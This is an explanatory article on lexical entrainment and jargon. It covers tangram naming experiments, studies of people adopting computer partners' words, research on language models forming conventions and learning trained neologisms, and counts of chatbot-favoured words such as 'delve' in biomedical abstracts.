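# How talking with AI models changes vocabulary, and what model jargon does to understanding

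## How repeated use creates a shared vocabulary

People who talk to each other regularly tend to settle on the same words for the same things, and some of those words mean little to anyone else. *Changing Ideas about Reference* (Clark and Bangerter, 2004) describes a laboratory task from the 1960s in which one person repeatedly described the same few abstract drawings to a partner. One drawing was first called "an upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and, a few rounds later, just "the martini". The partner needed only the short name by then, but someone who had missed the earlier rounds would not have known what it referred to.

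Shared vocabulary also forms in conversations with language models, the programs that generate text for chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Chatbots use some words unusually often, and people who read a lot of chatbot text may start to use them too. A person who talks with one chatbot for months can end up with names for things that their friends don't understand. Most of this vocabulary develops without anyone planning it. Psychologists had studied how such vocabularies form between people for decades before chatbots existed. Their experiments measured how much a shared vocabulary helped the partners and how well outsiders understood it.

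### The tangram experiment

The best-known of these studies, *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986), seated two Stanford University students on either side of an opaque screen. Each student had the same 12 cards, and each card showed a tangram, a black figure made of seven simple shapes. Many of the figures look a little like people, and none has an obvious name. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order. The other, the matcher, had them in a random order and had to rearrange them from the director's descriptions. Both could talk as much as they liked. The pair played six rounds, and the experimenters gave both students new random orders between rounds.

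In the first round, one director said that a figure "looks like a person who's ice skating", except with two arms sticking out in front. In the second round, the director asked about "the person ice skating that has two arms?" From the fourth round on, it was "the ice skater". On average, directors used 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth, with the steepest fall between the first two rounds. They also averaged 3.7 speaking turns per figure at the start and about one at the end.

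Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs attribute the change to how two people agree on a name. The director describes a card, and the matcher has to accept the description before the pair can move on. The matcher can accept it by saying "okay" or by staying silent while the director goes on to the next card. If the matcher hesitates, the director adds something. One director offered "the rabbit", heard only a drawn-out "uh", and explained that the rabbit was asleep, with its ears and head pointing down. The matcher then said okay. Matchers asked for more, by hesitating or in similar ways, on 36% of placements in the first round and 3% in the last. The simplest exchange, in which the director gives one phrase and the matcher accepts it as it stands, rose from 18% of placements to 84%.

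The matcher can also supply the name. When one director hesitated over the last figure, the matcher suggested "chair" and the director adopted it. Sometimes a pair finds a name without agreeing on what the figure looks like. Clark and Bangerter mention a director who, after one such disagreement, called the figure "your monk and my machine gun" from then on, a name that worked only for that pair.

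Within a round, descriptions got shorter as the matcher placed cards, because fewer remained and the director needed less information to single one out. In the first round, directors used 4.6 fewer words with each further position, but by the sixth the drop was only 0.4 words per position. The number of remaining cards fell in the same way in every round, so if that alone explained the shorter descriptions, the drop would have stayed the same. By the sixth round, the pair had names that worked whichever other cards were left.

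The experiment used only eight pairs of undergraduates and one kind of material, and it does not by itself show how much the matcher's replies contributed. The martini glass task, designed by Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer, gives some evidence on this because some speakers talked to a live partner and others to a tape recorder. With a live partner, the average description fell from ten words to two. Accounts of the tape-recorder group differ. Clark and Bangerter report no shortening, while *Interaction in dialogue*, Catchpole's 2006 doctoral thesis at the University of Edinburgh, reports some, though less than with a live partner. On either account, replies speed up the shortening considerably.

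### Common ground and conceptual pacts

A short name works only if both partners have the background needed to understand it. This background is called common ground, and it consists of what the parties to a conversation know and know that they share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* gives the example of two men, Barney and Fred, who both know that a woman named Betty will be in town tomorrow. If neither realises that the other knows, her visit is not part of their common ground, and Barney cannot simply allude to it and expect Fred to follow. Herbert Clark, in his chapter *Common ground*, argues that people need common ground for everything they do together, since they can coordinate only by appealing to information they think they share.

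Clark and Bangerter call common ground communal when it comes from belonging to the same community. They imagine two strangers at a party who discover that they both teach at the University of Illinois. Each can then say "the stadium" or "the road to Chicago" and rely on the other to understand. Personal common ground comes from what two people have said to each other or perceived together, such as a walk that one of them has just described. "The ice skater" relies on personal common ground, because being a Stanford student would not have helped anyone pick the right card.

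People in conversation tend to settle on the same words for the same things, which psychologists call lexical entrainment. Brennan (1996), in *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog*, observes that the words for a thing vary a great deal between conversations but very little within one. She adds that people often adopt the terms computer systems use, too.

In the same year, Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark proposed that repeating a name reflects an agreement as well as a habit. Two partners who settle on "the ice skater" have agreed to see the figure as a skater. Brennan and Clark called this a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement about how to think of a thing. Speakers hedge at first, with "sort of" or "looks like", and drop the hedges once their partner accepts the name. If the director then switched to "the ballerina", the matcher would reasonably conclude that "the ice skater" no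 longer fit.

If partners form pacts, they should keep an agreed term even after a simpler one would do, which a theory of pure efficiency does not predict. Clark and Bangerter describe how Brennan and Clark tested this with pictures. One group of participants had a set of 12 pictures that included three different shoes, so they had to say something like "the dress shoe" to single one out. Another group had only that one shoe in their set and called it "the shoe". The experimenters then gave the first group a set with the single shoe. Most speakers still said "the dress shoe", even though "the shoe" would have been enough, and the more firmly a pair had established the term, the longer they kept it. Speakers who got a new partner at this point tended to drop the extra word.

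Clark co-wrote both the study and this account of it, and there is a rival explanation. Catchpole describes Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod's argument that much of the convergence is priming, in which a word that someone has just heard or spoken comes to mind more easily the next time, without any agreement. A pact better explains how speakers behave with new partners, because priming alone gives a speaker no reason to change the word when the listener changes. *When conceptual pacts are broken* raises a similar question about listeners, who may be relying on a pact or only on precedent, the association of an object with an expression. Both mechanisms may well operate in the same conversation. Entrainment names only the behaviour, so the term can describe a language model repeating a user's word, whether or not the model agreed to anything.

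### What an overhearer misses

Someone who hears two people develop a shared vocabulary may still understand it less well than they do. Michael Schober and Herbert Clark tested this in 1989 by adding a third person to the tangram task, an overhearer who listened to the director and the matcher and tried to arrange the same figures. Catchpole reports that overhearers understood less of the conversation than matchers did, although they heard the same words. Falling behind did not seem to be the reason, since some overhearers could stop and start the tape as often as they liked, with no apparent benefit.

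The account of naming as a joint process explains why. Partners work on a description only until it is good enough for their own purposes, so the director stops explaining once the matcher understands, even if the overhearer doesn't. A matcher who doesn't see a rabbit can say so, and the director will describe the ears and the drooping head, but an overhearer with the same trouble can only hope that the matcher asks.

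In her own experiments, Catchpole tested how well outsiders understood tangram descriptions. She played recordings to 72 students, who had to pick the right figure out of 20 on a screen. Guessing would have been correct 5% of the time. Students who heard a speaker's first description of each figure chose correctly 54% of the time, and other students, who heard only the eighth description, chose correctly 42% of the time. The pairs in Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's experiment misplaced only 2% of their figures, but the comparison is rough because they had fewer figures to choose from, could ask questions and had played the earlier rounds.

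Catchpole's data do not support the idea that private agreements caused the fall from 54% to 42%. Half of the original speakers had talked to partners who were not allowed to answer. If private agreements were the cause, later descriptions should have become harder for outsiders to follow mainly when both partners could speak. Scores fell from 64% to 47% in those conversations and from 46% to 32% when the partner was silent, and the statistical test found no reliable difference between the two declines. Shorter descriptions may explain most of the loss, since the average length fell from 29.5 words to 12.2. Her students were also at a disadvantage compared with Schober and Clark's listeners because they never heard the earlier rounds, which makes them more like someone who opens a long chat near its end.

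More encouragingly, students in the same experiment did better with conversations (55%) than with speakers whose partners stayed silent (41%), averaged over early and late descriptions. When Catchpole cut the partner's voice out of the conversations, the score dropped only to 51%, a difference too small to count as reliable. Outsiders seem to have benefited mostly from the way a speaker talks when somebody is answering.

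### Jargon and its two functions

Jargon here means terms that members of a group understand and outsiders do not. The terms need not be technical, and the group can be a profession, a company or two people working with a set of tangram cards.

One function of jargon is to save effort. The tangram figures measure this directly, and a more recent experiment shows that people can also save effort by naming groups of things, not only by dropping words. In *Emergence of compositional abstractions in human collaborative assembly*, one participant, the Architect, saw a picture of two towers made of domino-shaped blocks and told another, the Builder, how to build them. Early instructions placed the blocks one or two at a time, for example two horizontally, side by side, one spot from the left. With repetition, pairs began to use labels such as "upside down u" and "long C" for whole arrangements.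 These labels gave the partners new units to think and talk in, but they also make the conversation harder for an outsider to follow, because the outsider lacks the grouping as well as the word.

Jargon also marks membership in a group. The two strangers from Illinois could say "the stadium" because they had established that they belonged to the same community. Someone who uses a group's terms with ease also gives its members a reason to treat him as one of them. People can deliberately use shared knowledge to exclude others. Clark and Bangerter point out that a speaker can keep bystanders from knowing who he means by telling a friend "You know who has just arrived". None of the experiments described so far measured how jargon marks membership, and the tangram pairs had no group to impress. This function is hard to separate from jargon's use as a shortcut, since people can keep using a term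 to show membership after they no longer need the shortcut.

Model-induced jargon is jargon that people encounter or adopt because a language model uses it. The model may have coined the term or borrowed it from a specialist field, and a reader who knows neither the term nor the field can't tell which. Researchers have separately measured how unfamiliar terms hinder readers.

### Three changes that people confuse

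The claim that AI is changing how people talk can mean several different things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

A model's vocabulary can change between versions: a new version may use a word more often than the previous one did. Researchers can detect this by giving both versions the same requests and counting words. The change reaches every user of the new version at once and doesn't depend on any change in their habits.

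People who read a chatbot's prose every day can pick up its common expressions and later use them on their own, for example in a meeting. To show this, researchers need samples of people's own language from before and after the exposure. Written text is poor evidence because an email polished by a chatbot can contain words the sender hasn't learned.

A person and a model can also build terms together within one conversation. This is the case most like the tangram game, except that both human partners remembered "the ice skater". In an ordinary chat, the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, don't change. The new term is stored only in the text of the conversation, which the software supplies to the model again at each turn. When the user opens a new chat, the model no longer has the term, though the user may still remember it. Some products store notes from earlier conversations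 and supply them to the model in later ones, which can make a private vocabulary last for months for both the user and the model.

Any of these changes can cause vocabulary drift, a gradual shift in which words a speaker, group or model uses and how often. Each change can also contribute to the others. For example, a user might adopt a model's phrase and publish a page containing it, which a developer might then collect as training text for the next model. Each such loop has to be studied separately to establish whether it has a noticeable effect.

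### Where a model's verbal habits come from

A language model's first habits reflect the mix of books, web pages and other writing that developers train it on. From this enormous collection, it learns to predict the next word or piece of a word. Developers then train it to behave like an assistant, using examples of good answers and scores for answers it produces itself. These scores are the reward signal, and training makes outputs with high scores more likely. The scores often derive from human preferences. People choose the better of two answers, and developers train a second model to predict such choices and score answers on a large scale. If the people choosing slightly favour a certain tone, or if the scoring model has picked up a quirk, training can amplify it into a habit that nobody requested. Tangram partners corrected each other within seconds, whereas a user who objects to a word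 the model overuses may get a different one only for the rest of the chat. The habit remains until the developer trains the model again.

### Use and prohibition

A person and a model exchange information through a channel, which consists of the text or speech they use and the habits that govern it. Repeated exchanges can change the channel's vocabulary without any rule, a process called shaping by use. Nobody told the directors at Stanford to be brief or to avoid the word "ballerina". They kept the terms their partners accepted and dropped others. A prohibition, by contrast, is an explicit rule against a word, a style or all machine-written text. Someone can set it in advance, even without taking part in the conversation. A company may forbid an expression that causes no confusion between its staff and its chatbot because its customers do not understand it. Shaping by use takes such absent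 readers into account only if one of the partners has them in mind.

Rules about how people may communicate can have unintended effects. In another of Catchpole's experiments, one person described Lego blocks to a partner. Some partners could speak freely, some had to keep silent, and some could give only minimal signals, such as saying "expand". The describers used more words per round when their partners were limited to minimal signals than in either of the other conditions. Catchpole suggests that they knew their partner needed more but could not find out what, so they said everything they could think of. The rule restricted how listeners could reply rather than forbidding a word, but it still took away the means by which the partners would otherwise have found a shorter description.

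## Experiments on who adopts whose words

### A partner believed to be a computer

*The role of beliefs in lexical alignment* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2011) reports five experiments by psychologists at the University of Edinburgh on whether people adopt a word more readily from a machine than from a person. Participants took turns with a partner, naming pictures and picking the pictures that the partner named. The experiments used objects with a usual name and a less common but acceptable one, such as "bench" and "seat". The experimenters told participants that the partner was either a person or a computer, but every response came from a script, so only the participants' beliefs differed. Participants tended to repeat the partner's words in both typed and spoken dialogue. They did so more when they believed the partner was a computer, and they repeated a computer's words more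 when the experimenters had presented it as less capable.

*Linguistic alignment between people and computers* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2010) describes a study that the group ran in 2004 with the same kind of task. Participants typed to a partner who was supposedly in another room. In one experiment, they named an object twice using the usual word, and each time the screen showed that the partner had picked the right picture. The partner then called the same object by an unusual word. When participants named it again, they switched to the unusual word 67% of the time if they believed the partner was a computer and 15% of the time if they believed it was a person.

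By that point the pair had something close to a conceptual pact, and the partner broke it. Participants mostly kept the word that had worked if their partner was another person, but mostly gave it up if their partner was a computer.

Priming cannot explain the gap, because both groups read the same word at the same point in the task. Politeness doesn't explain it either, because people have no obvious reason to be more worried about implying that a computer's word was wrong than that a person's was. Branigan and colleagues conclude that speakers were mainly trying to make themselves understood. A speaker who doubts that a computer will understand "bench" can be sure that it understands "seat", because it has just used that word.

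This is puzzling because the computer had already responded correctly to the usual word twice. Another of the group's studies suggests that such doubts arise easily and last. All participants believed they were dealing with a computer. During startup, some saw a screen for a basic version, with a 1987 copyright date and an invented magazine review praising its low price. Others saw a screen for an advanced version, with a current date and a review of its sophisticated features. The program then behaved identically for everyone and made no errors. Participants still rated the advanced version as more competent afterwards, and they copied the basic version's words more.

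People seem to revise their opinion of a human partner faster. The group told participants that they were typing to another person, and told some of them that this person was not a native speaker of English. Participants copied the supposed non-native speaker more when they had no sign of how well the communication was going, but the difference disappeared once they could see that the partner had understood their own first choice of word.

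Beliefs about the partner don't explain all of the copying. The same researchers looked at sentence structure, such as whether participants wrote "the pirate showing the sailor the cake" or "the pirate showing the cake to the sailor". Participants tended to reuse the structure their partner had just used. When their verb differed from the partner's, they copied supposed computers about as much as supposed people, as priming predicts. They copied supposed computers more only when the verb was the same. Branigan and colleagues suggest that the repeated verb made people more aware that they had a choice of structure.

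The review also describes Brennan's experiments with a simulated database system, in which the "computer" sometimes answered a query with a different word from the user's. Even when it had not questioned the user's word, users adopted the new one between 25% and 80% of the time, depending on the condition. *How People Talk to Computers, Robots, and Other Artificial Communication Partners* (Fischer, 2006) recommends that designers use this tendency to steer people towards wording that a system can process. Such a system would rely on shaping by use, but in a direction a designer had chosen in advance.

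### When the partner is a language model

Participants in the Edinburgh experiments imagined a fairly limited program. Today's chatbots write fluently, so people may have less reason to help them by copying their words. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026), which reviews how people adapt to partners they consider more or less competent in language, concludes from two recent studies that the extra copying does not seem to extend to language models. Blevins found that users in typed conversations converged on the words and style of one provider's models at roughly the rate seen between people. Li had participants talk to the same human assistant, described in different ways, and they copied the assistant's sentence structures less when they believed it was artificial.

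Both results fit the idea that people adapt to what they think a partner can handle, but neither study repeated the bench experiment. Blevins compared chatbot conversations with separate collections of human text, which may differ in topic and purpose. Li measured grammar, and even the Edinburgh group found a grammar advantage for computers only under some conditions. A naming task with a chatbot as the supposed partner would better test whether the 2004 gap has closed.

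Some copying seems to happen whatever people think of the partner. In three experiments by Dunn and Cai, which the review also covers, participants described pictures to a partner who either always or never added a needless detail, such as "the blue square" when there was only one square. Participants followed the partner's habit, and the researchers detected no difference between partners believed to be computers and partners believed to be people. A user who starts writing longer messages to a long-winded chatbot may therefore be doing what they would do with a long-winded colleague.

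People can also adopt a partner's way of describing things without repeating the partner's words, which a count of repeated words would miss. Zhang and Cai paired participants with a partner who described people by their clothes instead of their jobs, calling a doctor "the white coat", for example. Participants began to do the same with new pictures and described a lawyer as "wearing a tie". They did this more for a child than for an adult, and more for a non-native speaker than for a native one.

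All these tasks used things that participants could already name. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar tax rule or software error may have no word of their own for it, and might adopt the model's term for lack of an alternative. This is a likely way for people to pick up jargon from models, but the 67% figure doesn't measure how often it happens.

### A voice assistant's terms in team conversation

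A word from a machine enters a group's vocabulary only if people then use it with each other. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) tested this with 69 people in 20 teams of three or four, who spent 40 minutes on a puzzle over a video call. The puzzle shows treasure chests, some of them cursed, and the team has to infer the rule behind each curse. For example, a chest has the "octopus curse" if its gems are separated rather than touching. Many of the symbols have no standard names, so teams need to choose names for them.

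An assistant introduced as the "Puzzle Master" played recorded messages at fixed intervals and could not respond to the team. Ten teams got useful hints and ten got misleading or irrelevant ones. Within each group of ten, five teams heard a professional voice actor and five heard a robotic synthetic voice.

Because the assistant spoke at set times, the researchers could treat each message as a small intervention. They listed the objects that teams were likely to talk about and recorded, for every mention, whether the speaker used the assistant's term or a different one. If a team that has been saying "diamonds" switches to "gems" after the assistant says "gems", the assistant may be the reason, but teams also settle on common terms on their own. The researchers therefore used a method called difference-in-differences, which compared the change for objects the assistant had just mentioned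 with the change for objects it had not mentioned during the same stretch of conversation. If use of the assistant's terms rose by 20 percentage points for the mentioned objects and by 5 for the others, the estimated effect of the message would be 15 points. The analysis also adjusted for lasting differences between teams and between objects.

For objects central to the puzzle, the share of mentions that used the assistant's term rose by an average of 6 percentage points after a message. The effect varied with the kind of assistant. The estimates below are sums of coefficients from the researchers' regression, and each is based on five teams.

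| Assistant in the study by Riedl and colleagues | Change in use of its terms for central objects |
|---|---|
| Human-sounding, helpful | +15 percentage points |
| Human-sounding, unhelpful | +11 percentage points |
| Robotic, helpful | +6 percentage points |
| Robotic, unhelpful | −1 percentage point |

When the assistant had a human voice, the gap between helpful and unhelpful messages could easily be due to chance. Both robotic versions had reliably less effect than the helpful assistant with a human voice.

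The teams generally did not trust the assistant, and 77% of participants did not regard it as a member of the team, yet on average they adopted its terms. Riedl and colleagues conclude that exposure itself drives the effect, whatever people think of the source, but their estimates don't support so general a claim. The assistant with a robotic voice and useless hints had practically no effect on how teams named the central objects, although teams were just as exposed to its words. The average also doesn't show that the people who distrusted the assistant were the ones who adopted its terms. A team that has received a good hint about "the octopus rule" also has a practical reason to keep calling it that.

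The researchers base part of their argument on peripheral terms, such as the words for the symbols and the gems. Use of the assistant's terms for these objects rose by 11 points after unhelpful messages and fell by 16 points after helpful ones. They infer that teams consciously resisted an unhelpful assistant on matters central to the puzzle but picked up its words elsewhere. This doesn't explain why people used the assistant's terms less after helpful messages. It also doesn't fit the 11-point rise for central objects when an unhelpful assistant had a human voice, and the analysis covered only two peripheral objects.

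Teams also talked more about whatever the assistant had just mentioned. This effect is separate from adopting the assistant's terms, because a team can take up a subject and keep its own name for it. The two may support each other, since a team that keeps returning to a subject needs a convenient name for it.

The researchers also counted pronouns, which can mark membership in a group. "We" was the most common pronoun in teams with a helpful, human-sounding assistant and rare in teams with an unhelpful, human-sounding one. By the same measure, teams with the unhelpful robotic assistant seemed particularly cohesive. Riedl and colleagues suggest that these teams united against the robotic voice because they could easily treat it as an outsider. But with five teams in each condition, one or two talkative teams could produce much of the pattern.

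The assistant in this experiment was a set of recordings, not a language model. Riedl and colleagues accept that a static set of instructions would probably have had a similar effect. They see generative AI as different because its wording varies too much for anyone to review in advance, whereas someone could review an instruction sheet.

### From chatbot drafts to speech

In a companion experiment, the same researchers had people use a working chatbot, then studied their speech afterwards. They asked 97 people, mostly students, to answer five customer complaints with help from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One complaint was about films that kept buffering. ChatGPT drafted a reply to each complaint, and participants could then ask for as many changes as they liked. They typically made one request.

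The researchers had given ChatGPT one of two hidden instructions. For some participants it suggested warm, empathetic replies, and for others it suggested formal replies that stuck to company guidelines. The instruction changed the words participants saw. "Sorry" appeared in the material shown to 35 participants in the empathetic condition and 3 in the formal one, while "regarding" appeared for 3 participants in the empathetic condition and 32 in the formal one.

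An experimenter then interviewed each participant face to face for about five minutes, without knowing which version the participant had used. The experimenter asked about the task, such as what approach a customer service team should agree on, and avoided the AI. The researchers counted how many words in each utterance had also appeared in the participant's exchange with ChatGPT.

Some overlap is inevitable, because anyone who discusses complaints will say "customer" and "response". To allow for this, the researchers compared each utterance with the words that a randomly chosen participant in the opposite condition had seen, and repeated this 2,000 times with new random choices. On average, an utterance shared 3.00 words with the speaker's own chatbot exchange and 2.79 with someone else's. If the chatbot's style had no effect, a difference this large would arise in about 2% of cases. The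 result held when the researchers removed utterances that mentioned the AI.

The difference is small. Riedl and colleagues describe it as roughly one additional word in a typical 20-word utterance, based on a 16% increase in a regression. The raw averages suggest a much smaller difference, about one extra word in every five utterances.

It is also unclear what the participants had picked up. The interviewers asked them how they would approach complaints, and someone who has just sent five apologetic replies may say "sorry" because they now see apologising as part of the job. Riedl and colleagues count this as influence on thinking as well as on language, which is reasonable, but the experiment cannot show whether participants preferred a word itself or what it is used to do, such as apologise. A better test of wording alone would have the two chatbots give the same advice in different words.

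By analysing speech instead of the finished replies, the researchers did at least avoid counting words that participants had merely accepted in ChatGPT's drafts.

### Why a model may not shorten its own names

The tangram game requires both partners to adapt, so researchers have also used repeated naming games to test whether language models adapt. A model can play either the matcher or the director. Researchers need to measure accuracy as well as message length, because a short message is not a successful convention if the matcher picks the wrong picture.

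*Talk Less, Interact Better* (Yilun Hua and Yoav Artzi, 2024) tested models that could process images. Some of the models could follow a partner whose language became more efficient, but they did not spontaneously make their own language more efficient. Some, such as GPT-4, did so only with heavy-handed instructions. These models are now several generations old, so the result describes an early stage of the technology.

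The difference between the two roles makes sense given what each requires. To understand "the ice skater", a model has to connect the phrase with a longer description earlier in the conversation. Ordinary text is full of such references, so learning to predict the next word gives a model plenty of practice. Producing the short form also requires a reason to leave words out, and a model, unlike a human director, doesn't get tired of repeating a long description. People who rate its answers may also prefer complete ones, and if they see only one answer at a time, they can't reward a description for being shorter than the previous one.

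This explanation is plausible, but a model might also keep its descriptions long because it has learned to avoid ambiguity, or because it copies the form of its own earlier messages. Further training can change this behaviour. In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) trained models on examples of conventions forming, and the models then did better on tests of this ability. The failure therefore seems to depend at least partly on what developers train models to do.

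If a model understands shortened names but never introduces them, the user creates most of the shared vocabulary and can at least follow it. If the model also shortens its own terms, it needs some evidence that the user understands them. In the tangram experiments, directors got that evidence when their partners hesitated, but a model gets no comparable signal when a user silently skips over an unfamiliar abbreviation.

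### Coining words for a model

Developers can completely separate understanding from production by giving a model a new word that it can read but not write. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) did this in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* with Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model from Google. A language model converts each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. The researchers added an embedding for an invented word and left the rest of the model unchanged.

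The new word started with the embedding of an unrelated existing word, such as "accurate". The researchers then added a request along the lines of "Give me a *blank* answer" to 700 everyday questions, with the new word in the blank. In one test, they paired the questions with single-sentence answers and with the long answers that Gemma would normally give. Training adjusted the embedding to make the single-sentence answers more probable, both in absolute terms and relative to the long ones. None of the examples included a definition of the word, so its meaning had to come from the kind of answer that followed.

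To measure success, Hewitt and colleagues calculated how much of the distance between normal behaviour and the training examples the new word covered:

(score with the new word − normal score) ÷ (score of the training examples − normal score)

Gemma's answers to the questions normally averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of this gap, shortening the answers to about two sentences. Seven such words, including ones for flattery, refusal and deliberately wrong answers, closed an average of 92% of the gap. The word for long answers closed the least, at 36%.

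The method also worked for less obvious meanings. One word made Gemma bring islands into its answers, so that advice on getting promoted might start with being cut off from the mainland. For another word, the researchers chose answers to which a stronger model, from Google's Gemini series, assigned a higher probability. People have no ordinary word for that property and might struggle to recognise it in a text. Putting examples of such answers in the prompt did not reliably produce the property, but a trained word could.

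Hewitt and colleagues then asked Gemma what its new words meant. It said the word for wrong answers signalled a lack of complete or coherent answers, and called the wrong answers "a digital shrug". Gemma might have invented these descriptions, so the researchers tested them by putting them into the prompt in place of the new words. On average, longer descriptions covered 83% of the distance to the training examples. One of the exceptions was a word that made Gemma use "like" very often. The word covered 103% of the distance but Gemma's description of it covered only 32%, so the model could follow the word much better than it could explain it.

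When asked for synonyms of the new word for single-sentence answers, Gemma included "lack" in its list. The request "Give me a lack answer" cut Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer from 37 sentences to 4 in Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger model that had never encountered the new embedding. When asked for a "lack" recipe for tiramisu, Gemma gave a few clipped phrases that named the main ingredients and ended with the instruction to repeat.

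Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word whose effect on models seems unrelated to its meaning for people. Someone who saw it in another person's prompt would probably think it was a typo. It therefore resembles jargon, but for models rather than a group of people. It also shows that people and models can treat a familiar-looking word differently.

The example began as an informal experiment. Single-word synonyms were usually much less effective; the first one on Gemma's list covered 25% of the distance on average, and the best covered 39%. Both models that responded to "lack" come from Google, so the word may have no such effect on other developers' models. The claim that people would not understand it is the researchers' own judgement. If they had asked people for "lack answers", some might well have guessed that this meant short ones.

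Ordinary users can't change a model's embeddings, so they have to define a term in conversation. Hewitt and colleagues also tested this by giving models ten examples of a new word's meaning in the prompt. The larger Gemini-2.5-Pro did quite well, but Gemma did far worse than it had with a trained word. Whether a user can teach a model a private term depends a good deal on the model.

Trained words also can't spread through conversation as "the ice skater" did, because the researchers did not allow Gemma to generate them and another model would have no embedding for them. But "lack" is already in everybody's vocabulary, so a user could copy it from one prompt to another without knowing why it works.

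### What happens after the session

The team puzzle took 40 minutes, and participants in the customer service study went straight from the computer to their interviews. Riedl and colleagues note that they did not follow anyone for days or weeks. A word someone read a few minutes ago may come to mind easily but be forgotten by the next morning. It may also become a permanent part of their vocabulary if they read it every day for three months. A single session can't show which will happen.

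Participants in both studies had to interact with an AI, so the researchers warn against treating the results as an estimate of how often AI influences people's language in ordinary life. Users at home or at work choose what to ask, skip much of the answer, and can switch chatbots if the style annoys them.

People's beliefs about their partner may change as well. In Edinburgh, a start-up screen was enough to affect which words people used for the rest of a session. After months of getting sensible answers from the same model, a user might stop adapting their wording to it. But they might adapt more if they learn that some phrasings get better answers, in which case copying the model's terms would be a practical skill.

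Over longer periods, it is harder to tell where a speaker learned a word. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites evidence that words favoured by ChatGPT rose abruptly in spontaneous speech within two years of its release. But any one speaker could have learned such a word from a chatbot, a colleague or a news article. Riedl and colleagues had a record of every word that ChatGPT had shown their participants, but nobody has a comparable record of the words a person encounters over two years. Researchers could better trace the source by giving people chatbots with different vocabularies for several months and recording their conversations with other people before and well after that period.

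Such a study would also let both sides adapt, which the experiments with scripted partners ruled out. If a user says "couch" and the model repeats it, the user has both used and read the word, and priming should make it more likely next time. Branigan and colleagues describe this as a spiral in which each repetition reinforces the next. An experiment in which a scripted partner introduces "seat" once can show how a word enters a conversation, but not how strongly months of repetition might entrench it.

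## The spread of "delve" and other chatbot words

Researchers can count words in large collections of text and speech from before and after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. They look for marker words, which language models use much more often than people did before ChatGPT. "Delve" is the best known. If it becomes common soon after millions of people start using a chatbot that uses it often, the chatbot is a likely cause. But in written text, the increase may come from chatbots supplying the word rather than from people picking it up.

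### Counting excess words

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) estimated excess word use the way statisticians estimated excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic, by comparing actual numbers with those expected from earlier years. The study used 15.1 million English abstracts (summaries of research papers) from 2010 to 2024, taken from PubMed, a database of biomedical research.

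For each word, they calculated the share of a year's abstracts that contained it at least once. They then projected the share for 2024 from the two years before chatbots could have had much effect:

expected share in 2024 = share in 2022 + 2 × (share in 2022 − share in 2021)

Suppose a word appeared in 10% of abstracts in 2021 and 10.5% in 2022. Continuing that trend gives an expected share of 11.5% for 2024, so if the word appeared in 15% of abstracts that year, the excess is 3.5 percentage points. If a word had become rarer between 2021 and 2022, the researchers assumed it would stay at its 2022 level, which kept their estimates of the excess low. They left 2023 out of the projection because some authors were already using ChatGPT that year.

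The excess for "potential" was 5.2 percentage points, from which Kobak and colleagues infer that models processed at least 5.2% of the year's abstracts. Editing one abstract can add at most one to the number containing "potential", so an excess of 5.2 points requires at least 5.2 edited abstracts in every 100. The true share is probably higher, because models don't put "potential" into every abstract they edit, and some of the edited abstracts would have contained the word anyway.

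A rare word can become many times more common while its share of abstracts rises by only a tiny amount in percentage points. For such words, the researchers divided the observed share by the expected share. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, "underscores" in about 14 times as many, and "showcasing" in about 11 times as many.

To raise the lower bound, the researchers counted abstracts that contained at least one word from a set, so an abstract with both "crucial" and "notably" counted only once. A set of 291 rarer words gave an excess of 13.6 points, and a set of ten common words, including "across", "crucial" and "insights", gave 13.4. The average, 13.5%, is their lower bound for 2024, or at least 200,000 papers a year. The two sets share no words, but the researchers applied them to the same abstracts and chose each set to make its excess as large as possible,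 so the close agreement is a little less impressive than it looks.

Scientific vocabulary also changes for other reasons. In 2017, "zika" appeared in 40 times as many abstracts as expected. The researchers repeated the analysis for every year from 2013 and labelled each excess word as content or style without seeing its year. The pandemic produced up to 190 excess words in a year, almost all of them content words such as "respiratory". In 2024 there were 454, almost all of them style words such as "intricate". A new disease explains a rise in "respiratory", but it is hard to think of a research topic that would explain a rise in "notably".

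### From a lower bound to an estimate

*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026), from the same research group, used open-access papers from PubMed Central, which stores full texts, and started from the 379 style words found in the earlier study. In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, against an expected 33%. The method described above would give a lower bound of 17% for the share of abstracts written with LLM help, but the data support a higher one.

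The observed share is a mixture of two groups of abstracts. If *m* is the share that a model has edited, then:

observed share = (1 − *m*) × share in human texts + *m* × share in model-edited texts

Solving for *m* gives:

*m* = (observed share − human share) ÷ (model share − human share)

Nobody knows what share of model-edited abstracts contain "these", but assuming they all do gives the smallest possible value of *m*, which is (0.50 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33), or about 25%. The simple subtraction gave only 17% because it ignored edited abstracts that would have contained "these" anyway.

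Holzwarth and colleagues then looked for the set of words that gave the highest bound. Nearly every text from 2025 contained at least one word from that set. They reason that nearly every model-edited text must contain one too, so the 100% in the formula is close to the truth and the bound can serve as an estimate. They estimate that 31% of abstracts were model-edited in 2024 and 68% in December 2025. For full papers, the estimate for December 2025 is 89%.

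The 89% includes any paper in which a model edited some part, perhaps only a paragraph. For random 255-word passages, the researchers estimated that models had been involved in 68% of those from Discussion sections and 32% of those from Methods sections.

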